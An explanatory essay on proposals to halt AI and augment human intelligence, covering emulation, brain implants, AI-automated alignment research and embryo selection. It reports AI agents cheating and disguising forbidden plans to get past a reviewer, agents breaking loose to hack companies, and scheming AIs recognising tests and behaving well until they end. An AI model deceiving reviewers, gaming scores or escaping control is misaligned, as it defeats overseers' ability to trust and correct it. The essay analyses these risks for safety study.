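He was not optimistic about the new plan. He called it one "Hail Mary pass" among several, and he doubted that genetically engineered people would have time to grow up. His other suggestions were much more modest than making someone smarter than Einstein. He thought people in brain scanners might learn to rationalise less if a light came on whenever they reasoned backwards from what they wanted to be true. He also mentioned scanning and simulating brains, which he considered dangerous but without the "utter lethality" of AI.

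Yudkowsky later summarized his message to humanity as "back off and augment", rather than back off and solve the problem with a clever theory. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who had worked with MIRI, asked how augmented people would solve it. He replied that they could do it however they liked once they no longer expected things to work that sometimes don't. He said he had guesses of his own, but any group that still needed them should "wait and augment harder". Another participant objected that few scientific fields have required every newcomer to work out the foundations alone. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have invented quantum mechanics but did useful work once they had learned it.

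In a discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, a participant said that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, both believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment with its current cognitive ability and should leave the problem to enhanced people, perhaps uploaded ones. One reply asked whether anyone had tried a longer training programme first. People routinely spend three or four years on a bachelor's degree and two more on a master's, but nobody had built anything comparable for alignment researchers. Training would be far cheaper than enhancement and could begin immediately, so it seems worth trying whether or not enhancement works.

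Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Their fullest case for augmentation is *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website. They think humans are nowhere near solving alignment, though they do not think it is unsolvable. They also think a researcher's belief that they have solved it is currently poor evidence that they have.

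Their example of overconfidence is alchemy. Believing that you have found the secret of turning lead into gold ought to feel different from knowing the nuclear physics that does it, but alchemists could not tell the difference. (Yudkowsky and Soares describe the physics as knocking neutrons off lead atoms, but making gold from lead means removing three protons.) People usually survive this kind of mistake, because one alchemist's overconfidence does not kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that overconfidence about a superintelligence would. They cite Einstein, who found the right theory from slight evidence, before satellite clocks could show the effects of general relativity. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice and correct their own rationalisations. They would still make mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident.

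Newton is a harder case for this argument than Einstein. He was among the ablest scientists who ever lived, yet he spent decades on alchemy, so intelligence at the top of the human range evidently does not guarantee good judgement about one's own theories. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this is why they ask for people beyond that range, but then they are predicting an ability that nobody has yet observed, and they write only that such people "might" acquire it.

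### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the website why they hold their present view, but not how they came to it. Comparing that view with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 shows which of his judgements changed.

| Question | 2006 | Since 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could unenhanced researchers align a superhuman AI? | Possibly, with an early start | Not realistically |
| How strong must enhancement be? | Enough to take a Nobel laureate beyond the human range | One or two steps beyond Einstein |
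| Would it arrive before superhuman AI? | Probably not | Probably not, unless AI development stops |
| What should people do about AI? | Build a friendly one first | Stop building it |

The middle two rows hardly differ. Yudkowsky's confidence in friendly AI collapsed, but he did not decide that enhancement would be quicker than he had thought or that a weaker form would be enough.

The inequality that summed up Dai's reply, $f > d\,s$, helps to show why this led Yudkowsky to call for a halt. His estimate of $f$, the chance that a friendly AI project succeeds first, fell almost to zero. But $q$, the chance that enhanced people arrive before any powerful AI, was also very small. A friendly AI project cannot lower $q$ by more than its full value, so $d$ had to be small. Both sides of the inequality were close to zero, so neither working on friendly AI nor waiting for enhanced people offered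 much hope. Only something that greatly increased $q$ could help, and a halt would do that.

The speed of AI progress probably contributed. Yudkowsky told Patel that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had in some ways gone a bit further than he expected its approach to go. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's position statement by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky and Soares, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. It predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

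Politics also mattered. In 2006 Yudkowsky thought it was impossible to get everyone to abandon a technology, but by 2023 his friends had told him that people outside the technology industry were more open to stopping than he had assumed. He still did not conclude that a halt was likely. He told Patel that he thought everyone was going to die, but that it would be foolish not even to say what ought to happen.

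His statements from 2026 fit this position. In an August debate with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, Yudkowsky expected the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026). Irving signalled strong disagreement. Some readers had suggested that if overconfidence is the main problem, better-organised institutions might fix it without biological enhancement. Yudkowsky's reference to "close neighbors" suggests that he did not expect modest reforms to be enough.

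*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026), a September post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, described how OpenAI's agents had broken loose that summer and begun hacking other companies. The same month, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that Yudkowsky had named the day after him and wished a happy Coxon Day to "all who will one day celebrate it" (*Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?*, 2026). The newspaper took this as a sign that Yudkowsky thought it was not too late to change course.

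### How long the halt must last

The plan to halt AI and augment humans makes three large assumptions:

- Governments enforce a halt, and it lasts until the alignment work is finished.
- Some method of enhancement produces a large number of people more capable than today's best researchers.
- Enough of those people choose to work on alignment, and do it carefully.

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmentation cannot run alongside AI development, because even people much smarter than Einstein probably could not solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race. They envision many augmented researchers working for years or decades. They also expect a halt to AI development to win support from people who dislike human enhancement, since supporters and opponents of enhancement can cooperate on stopping AI and argue about the rest later.

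Enhancement is decisive only if the halt falls within a certain range. Let $H$ be its length, $E$ the time until enhanced researchers are ready, $W_e$ the time they then need and $W_o$ the time ordinary researchers would need. The plan succeeds where ordinary research would not if

$$E + W_e \le H < W_o$$

If enhanced researchers are ready after 30 years and need another 20, they require a halt of 50 years. Ordinary researchers would finish at the same time if Muehlhauser's lower estimate of 50 years is right, so enhancement would save no time, but it would save a century if his upper estimate of 150 is right. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that ordinary researchers cannot reliably recognise a solution, $W_o$ has no useful limit and enhancement is necessary even with a very long halt.

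Holding AI back for 50 years would be hard because it keeps getting easier to build. Yudkowsky told Patel that if governments capped the computing power used in training runs, AI would still improve, though more slowly, as programmers found more efficient methods. If efficiency doubles every year and a dangerous system needs a thousand times as much effective computing power as the cap allows, the cap delays that system by about ten years. If governments wait until the gap is only thirtyfold, the delay is about five years. To last 50 years at this rate, a fixed cap would have to start about a quadrillion times below the danger level, so governments would need to keep tightening the cap or also stop research into more efficient methods.

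The halt does not have to cover all AI. In his *Time* article, Yudkowsky proposed an exception for systems that work only on biology and have not been trained on internet text. He and Soares still think such systems might speed up enhancement, but inspectors would have to spend decades telling permitted systems from forbidden ones.

There may be little time to arrange any of this. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggested early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody slows development. He argued that in many scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. If he is even roughly right, a child conceived now would be too young to help unless development halted. One supporter of dramatic enhancement could barely see how a ban might come about, and saw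 no way to get one thorough enough to stop reckless groups for ten or twenty years. A critic worried that a halt lasting generations would give dictatorships time to spread and entrench themselves using existing technology.

### What the enhanced people would have to do

The plan is for enhanced researchers to give a superintelligence goals that make outwitting it unnecessary, while they still control its design. Some critics doubt that even very intelligent people could manage such a machine. They argue that if someone with an IQ of 80 cannot control someone with an IQ of 200, a person with an IQ of 200 could not control a machine far above that. But the plan does not require the researchers to outwit the machine after building it.

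A better objection is that the plan merely passes the problem on to minds that do not exist yet. Critics of "back off and augment" compared it in this respect with OpenAI's plan to have future AI systems do alignment research. They added that developers can monitor and restrict an AI in ways that society would never accept for a person. But the two plans start with different problems. Enhancement begins with people whose motives are already broadly decent and tries to make them more intelligent, which is a problem in biology, provided that those motives survive. OpenAI's plan begins with intelligent machines and has to make their motives trustworthy, which is the alignment problem itself.

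It is harder to ensure that the enhanced people work on alignment at all. They might ignore the problem, or they might speed up dangerous AI, a possibility the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has analysed. One early suggestion was that people worried about AI should be among the first to use genetic enhancement and should raise their children to care about the issue. Yudkowsky's childhood is a reason not to rely on this. He told Patel, while making a different point about AI, that his parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew and that it "did not take at all".

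Selecting adults to enhance is more promising. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that some very smart people are very altruistic and that humans have a chance of telling who is kind. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution. They accept that people could reasonably worry about a power grab. These precautions are much easier to apply to adults than to embryos, because nobody can observe an embryo's character. If only genetic methods prove strong enough, the project would have to enhance many more children than the number of researchers it needs, then recruit from those who grow up kind and interested in the work.

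Enhanced people could also help without solving alignment. They might design better treaties and professional rules, or speed up science and medicine enough to reduce the pressure to rush towards superhuman AI. This would take less extraordinary ability than solving alignment, but they would still have to persuade everyone else to accept the treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether enhancement would work. They describe it as the most promising of several options to pursue after a halt, and recommend investing in others too.

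## Emulated brains, brain–computer links and AI researchers as middle routes

Three proposals fall between making humans smarter and building a friendly machine. Whole brain emulation would run copies of particular people on computers. Brain–computer links would join living people to AI so closely that the two act as one mind. The third proposal, which AI companies favour, is to have AI systems do most of the research needed to align their successors. AI systems that can do research already exist in an early form, brain implants work but are slow, and nobody has yet fully emulated even a fly's brain.

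### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides emulation into recording, mapping and modelling. Recording comes first because it needs a living brain. Researchers insert electrodes, or make neurons glow when they are active and film them through a microscope. Mapping is done after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors to produce a connectome, or complete wiring diagram. Programmers then build a model with that wiring and tune its artificial neurons until they fire as the recorded ones did. They can test the model on recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and see whether it behaves like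 the original.

In their terminology, a simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The difference matters for safety because work on superintelligence would put the copied person in situations unlike any in the diary, where an imitation of a trustworthy person could go wrong even after passing every ordinary test.

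Emulation is appealing because a project could choose whom to copy and how fast to run the copies. It could pick an adult whose character other people had observed for decades, and the copy would not need a childhood or an education. If the project needed a thousand alignment researchers, it could run a thousand copies. It could also try an enhancement on one copy and compare the result with the original. Running the copies fast would also shorten the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Copies thinking a hundred times faster than normal would complete 150 years of thinking, Muehlhauser's upper estimate for friendly AI, in eighteen months.

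The real gains would be smaller, because physical experiments would take as long as ever and a thousand copies of one person would share the same blind spots. If the original would accept a flawed proof, the copies probably would too. A project would do better to copy many different people, which would also make it harder for one person's copies to form a political bloc.

### Bostrom's three advantages

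In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered three ways emulation might be safer than AI and found objections to all of them. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book, summarises his arguments.

People have long experience of human minds, so they might predict an emulation's behaviour better than an AI's. But that experience covers only unmodified minds, and would be a much poorer guide to emulations altered to make them smarter. Bostrom added that designers could build an AI to be easy to understand, but this point is much weaker now that companies train neural networks instead.

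Emulations might also inherit human values. But an emulation that does useful paid work might be possible well before one that keeps its original's conscience, and a company could profit from the cruder version. Bostrom also doubted that human nature is a good template, because people are often not very nice. Choosing the right person to copy helps with that objection but doesn't make the copy more faithful.

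Finally, emulation might lead to a slower takeoff, a more gradual rise from human-level to vastly superhuman ability. Emulations might use computing power so inefficiently that little would be left for a sudden expansion. They might also be faster and more numerous than people without being deeper thinkers. A slower takeoff would leave more time to react, but Bostrom thought it would also make several competing powers more likely, which he considered bad. The guide questions whether the takeoff would be slower at all, since emulation could advance abruptly. A brain model missing one essential part may be almost useless, then start working as soon as someone supplies that part.

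Partial success could be dangerous too. Researchers who had learned how brain circuits work, but could not yet copy a whole brain, might use their knowledge to build neuromorphic AI. It would use the brain's methods but would not be a copy of any person, so it would not inherit anyone's values. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before emulation anyway. Bostrom worried that trying to build emulations could itself bring dangerous AI closer.

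Even if emulation succeeded completely, someone would probably build superintelligent AI later, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom expected the second to be less explosive, since the emulations would already be fast and numerous. If they were also smarter than ordinary people, they might control the new AI better. The group that developed emulation might also have a large enough lead to build AI with little interference from rivals.

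Let $r$ be the risk of disaster from going straight to AI, $e$ the risk from the emulation transition and $r'$ the risk from AI after that. Emulation first is safer only if

$$(1-e)(1-r') > 1-r$$

Take the invented values $r = 0.5$ and $e = 0.2$. If emulations cut the later risk to 0.3, the chance of getting through both transitions is 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without emulations, but if they cut it only to 0.4, the chance is 48 per cent. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the work produces neuromorphic AI first, and that this AI carries a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Even the better case then falls to about 48 per cent.

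Small changes in these guesses reverse the answer, and Bostrom also found it unclear whether emulation would help on balance. He thought promoting it made more sense for people pessimistic about humans solving the control problem, as Yudkowsky now is. The neuromorphic risk has probably shrunk since 2014. Companies have since built very capable neural networks without detailed brain maps, so emulation research can do less to hasten dangerous AI.

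### How far emulation has got

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that the result was not a copy of anybody's brain. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so it would have to run 12,000 times faster to think at a hundred times human speed.

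Measuring a brain is much harder. A copy can only be as faithful as the measurements behind it, according to a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. The largest complete brain map so far is of a male fruit fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*, who write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest human sample mapped at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

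The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome to roughly $100 for zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Prices may keep falling. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking the tracing alone would cost $7–21 billion. The Asimov Press essay, by a co-author of Zanichelli's report, now suggests about five years and $100 million. That estimate relies on a polymer that swells tissue until light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give neurons distinct colours, and AI software that checks the tracing. The essay calls it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably in the next few decades. That is likely to be too late unless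 AI progress slows sharply.

Even a perfect wiring diagram would not show how each neuron behaves. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain. Microscopes can scan preserved tissue slowly, but neural activity has to be recorded as it happens, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely difficult. Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer much of the neurons' behaviour from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably. This seriously weakens the hope that emulations would inherit human values, because a model with wrongly inferred settings might be capable but lack those values. Zanichelli and colleagues do not address whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality, although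 most of an emulation's value for safety depends on that.

Current fly models have large gaps too. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems presented a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that this was a complete brain emulation in a virtual body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes much more modest claims. The model uses a real connectome of about 140,000 neurons, but it simplifies the neurons and largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A handful of neurons steer the body through separate controllers trained to imitate a fly's movements, and engineers set by hand how strongly each signal affects movement. The visual system hardly influences what the fly does. Comparable omissions in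 a copied person could remove most of what made that person trustworthy.

Copying the brain alone may not be enough either. A map of the fly's entire nervous system suggests that local circuits throughout the body help control behaviour (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

A Stanford project has taken a different approach. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that scientists plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it, though doubts remain about whether this is feasible or useful. Such a model might predict brain activity well without reproducing its causes. It would then be a simulation, and could have the same weakness as the model trained on a diary.

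### Merging with AI

Merging with AI, a version of Vinge's close link between person and computer, appeals to people who doubt that humans could control a separate superintelligence. They argue that if the AI were an extension of someone's own mind, nobody would need to control it from outside, and the person would become more capable as the AI did. They see bandwidth as the main obstacle, because people can express their thoughts only as fast as they talk or type. According to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), Neuralink co-founder Elon Musk promised in October 2026 that the company's implant would far outpace the fastest human speech or typing within a few years.

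Today's implants are experimental medical devices, mostly for people who cannot move or talk, and communicating through them is slower than ordinary speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports on a paralysed man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Over nearly two years, he used a speech and cursor implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 words per minute and kept a full-time job. In formal tests, the system decoded more than 99 per cent of his words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000.

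Some systems are faster but less accurate. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists a record of 78 words per minute. That system got about a quarter of the words wrong, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Neuralink claims 75 words per minute, but El Español notes that the prototype has no scientific or regulatory certification. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a collection of the company's published figures, reports that some participants typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements.

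| Way of communicating | Words per minute |
| --- | --- |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | up to 40 |
| Speech implant in daily use at home | 56 |
| Neuralink speech prototype, company claim | 75 |
| Record speech implant | 78 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

Neuralink measures the speed of cursor control in bits per second. Several of its participants have reached 8 to 10, the average range for able-bodied people using a mouse. Conversation is still faster, at about 27 bits per second if a word carries roughly ten bits.

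A much faster implant would not make its user any smarter. These devices decode attempted speech or movement, so the person still has to decide what to say. Suppose someone gives an AI agent a twenty-word instruction. Saying it aloud takes seven and a half seconds, so an implant ten times faster would save less than seven seconds on a task that might take the agent hours. If the agent makes a thousand important decisions an hour and the person needs a minute to think about each, the person can review only 6 per cent of them, however fast the connection is.

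Neuralink has already tried something like this with one participant. Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that the participant used his implant to instruct an agent that runs Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, and can carry out tasks on a computer. Neuralink has not published detailed figures on the system's speed or accuracy. The system could give someone who cannot speak or move a great deal of independence. But the user is in the same position as anyone who types a request to Grok, and getting Grok to do what the user meant is still an alignment problem.

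Speech implants only read from the brain, and letting an AI send signals back would be a more radical step. The person might understand the AI's work better, but the AI could also change what the person wanted, and then it would be hard to tell which of them was in charge. Competition would make this worse, because if waiting for human approval slowed the combined mind, rivals could gain an advantage by letting their AI act alone. Merging is therefore safe only if the AI is already trustworthy, and merging was supposed to remove that requirement. An implant that directly improved memory or reasoning would avoid some of these problems, but it would be ordinary human enhancement, and faster communication is not evidence that such an implant is possible.

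### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI companies hope to use AI to solve alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe and criticise a typical version of this plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A company builds AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design safety tests, and checks that they are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The agents help to align a slightly more capable generation and gather evidence that it is safe, and that generation does the same for its successor. People hand over more of the research at each step, and give the agents primary responsibility once they outperform humans at all of it. Companies hope that this way no generation will have to align one much more capable than itself.

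Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested an early stage of this plan. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, and their automated researchers ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), and assigned five agents to each one. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that significantly damaged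 general ability.

The score for each benchmark was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7 would have closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on at least one benchmark scored zero overall.

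For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the humans earned $150.

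The comparison favored the AI, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a fair contest. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If every method were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 scores would be about eight points too high. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be only about three points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check, so the AI had little to beat. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and resources.

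A second comparison avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests the agents did not need an experienced researcher to choose their direction. Human ideas may still have helped, because all the agents had read the same research literature.

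Another experiment came closer to the companies' plan. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the safety audit score of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to 65 per cent. The released version scored 72 per cent. However, the audit covered only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The 2.4 per cent includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and another copy of Opus 4.8 made the final judgement.

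### The same plan with a different helper

The experiment succeeded in dealing with failures that researchers already know how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment also depends on questions that have no clear test and that people systematically misjudge. One is whether good results on today's tests mean that a much more capable AI will behave well when it has a real chance to do harm. Training agents on human approval makes the problem worse, because it leaves the errors that people fail to notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no human would think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it was in a test.

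Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new AI is scheming, and ten papers each provide evidence that is three times as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about one in 59,000. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is still a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong and the papers are worthless, the risk is about 5 per cent. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, so agreement among ten of them may be little better evidence than the conclusion of one.

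This is close to the overconfidence that Yudkowsky and Soares hope augmentation will overcome. Some critics see augmentation as the companies' own plan with augmented people instead of AI as the helper. They think AI is the better helper, partly because people have stronger incentives to control it. Developers can copy an AI, run the same test on it many times and retrain it when it fails. Chen and colleagues could search the written reasoning behind all 1,601 attempts, which would be impossible with human researchers' thoughts. AI helpers are also available now, while strongly augmented people are not.

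Augmented people would start with human values, and their mistakes would probably be more like the ones other people know how to catch. Developers can test and correct an AI only if the tests reveal its faults, and a capable scheming AI might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Developers therefore need to judge an AI's motives before they can rely on its research into AI motives. Augmentation largely avoids this circularity if people's values survive the process.

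The two kinds of helper could also work together. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose how to measure a failure, AI agents search for methods that reduce it, and humans refine the best ones. Smarter people would be most useful in judging whether the measurements mean anything, because Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors to do the most damage there. This would stop working once the agents' arguments became too hard for the people to follow, though augmentation or emulation could delay that.

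## How far and how soon human intelligence could be raised

Smarter people can take over the hardest parts of alignment research only if some method produces a large increase in intelligence soon enough. No biological method yet does both. Drugs act within an hour but have small effects. Genetic methods could have much larger effects, but mostly on people not yet born.

IQ tests set the average at 100 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. If scores follow the bell curve all the way up, about one person in 44 is above 130 and one in 31,600 is above 160. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement, wants there to be many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above average. On the same curve, only about one person in a trillion would score that high. He chose this target because he thinks alignment depends on philosophical problems that nobody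 alive can solve in time.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil mainly keep people awake and alert. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) cites research finding that extra blood sugar also improves performance on demanding mental tasks. Electrical and magnetic stimulation make chosen parts of the brain more or less active, but trials in healthy people have had small and inconsistent results. Nobody has shown that any of these methods permanently raises a healthy adult's general intelligence. For someone who is rested and fed, the benefit is probably a few IQ points at most. Combining them would not help much, because a second drug has little left to correct once the first has made a tired person alert.

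Benson-Tilsen has suggested a more ambitious kind of drug, which would give adults back a child's ability to learn. The body often controls large networks of genes with a few chemical signals, such as hormones, so the right signals might be enough. He does not claim to know whether this would work. The brain removes many long-distance connections during childhood, and a drug might not bring them back.

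### Choosing among embryos

Fertility clinics already test embryos for diseases caused by a single gene. They remove a few cells, read the DNA and implant an embryo without the faulty gene. Selection for intelligence uses the same procedure but ranks the embryos by polygenic score. At least one company offers to rank embryos by predicted cognitive ability, educational attainment and household income, according to USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*.

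The expected gain over picking an embryo at random, in IQ points, is

$$G = k_n \times 15\sqrt{R^2/2}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts, and $15\sqrt{R^2}$ is the standard deviation of predicted IQs in the whole population. The formula halves $R^2$ because the scores of full siblings have about half the variance of strangers' scores. $k_n$ is how many standard deviations above average the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve tends to be, which is 1.54 for ten embryos.

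If the score predicts 10 per cent of the variation, the spread among siblings is 3.35 points and choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 5 points. If it predicts 50 per cent, the spread is 7.5 points and the gain is about 11.5.

The second result matches the best-known estimate, from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples with a sibling spread of 7.5 points and found an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. By the formula, a gain that large requires a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ, and no existing score comes close. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that common genetic variants can explain a little over a third of the variation, which would cap the gain at about 9 points. Shulman and Bostrom expected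 embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

Extra embryos help less and less:

| Embryos | $k_n$ | Gain if $R^2 = 0.10$ | Gain if $R^2 = 0.33$ | Gain if $R^2 = 0.50$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8 | 15 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11 | 20 | 24 |

Choosing the best of a thousand embryos instead of the best of ten only about doubles the gain, and an ordinary IVF cycle produces far fewer than a thousand. The best embryo may also fail to implant. The second best of ten is typically only 1.00 standard deviations above average, so parents who have to use it lose about a third of the benefit.

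### Why predictions are weaker within families

These figures are still too optimistic if $R^2$ comes from comparing unrelated people. Suppose some variants are more common in wealthier families for historical reasons, and those families also send their children to better schools. The variants' weights in a polygenic score will then include part of the schools' effect. That helps the score predict differences between unrelated people, but it is useless for choosing among embryos that would grow up in the same home.

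*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* measures the difference, using 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins from England and Wales. Among unrelated adults, a score one standard deviation higher went with intelligence 0.30 standard deviations higher. Between twins in the same family, it went with a difference of only 0.15. Writing $b$ for this within-family figure, the gain becomes

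$$G = k_n \times 15 \times \frac{b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With $b = 0.15$, the best of ten embryos gains about 2.5 points. The twin sample leaves much uncertainty, so the true gain could be anywhere from about one to four points.

One commercial score seems to do much better. Its developers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and found a $b$ of about 0.36 on a short reasoning test. Short tests measure ability imprecisely, which makes any predictor look worse than it is. After correcting for this and adding 736 pairs of American children, the developers estimated $b$ at about 0.45, enough to gain about 7 points by choosing among ten embryos. The correction is reasonable because parents would be selecting for ability, not for luck on one test.

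But the developers have kept the details of their method secret, so outsiders can't verify the score's accuracy. One reviewer recommended rejecting their paper unless they disclosed those details. The tests within families covered only people of European ancestry. In the general American sample, the score's effect was about a third smaller in African Americans and apparently smaller still in East Asian Americans, though the sample included only 136 of the latter.

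One round of selection therefore probably raises IQ by between 2 and 7 points. That could be worthwhile for a family, but it would do little to create researchers of a new kind. A gain of 5 points would raise a child's chance of an IQ above 160 from one in 31,600 to about one in 8,100. Getting ten thousand such people would take about 80 million selected births, while any billion people with the standard distribution of IQ scores already include more than 30,000 of them.

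### Selecting again and again

Much larger gains would be possible if scientists could select over many generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with describing the current form of the idea in 2009. The process has four steps:

1. Test a group of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
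3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the scores are high enough, then implant an embryo.

Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the second step might take six months or less. If two selected embryos from different families are each 5 points above their families' averages, their offspring will also start about 5 points ahead, and the next round of selection adds to that. Ten rounds would add 50 points in roughly five years, or 25 points at 2.5 a round and 70 at 7 a round. These totals are upper limits, because selection gradually uses up the variation it depends on. Each generation also reshuffles the DNA, which separates the markers in the score from the variants that affect the brain.

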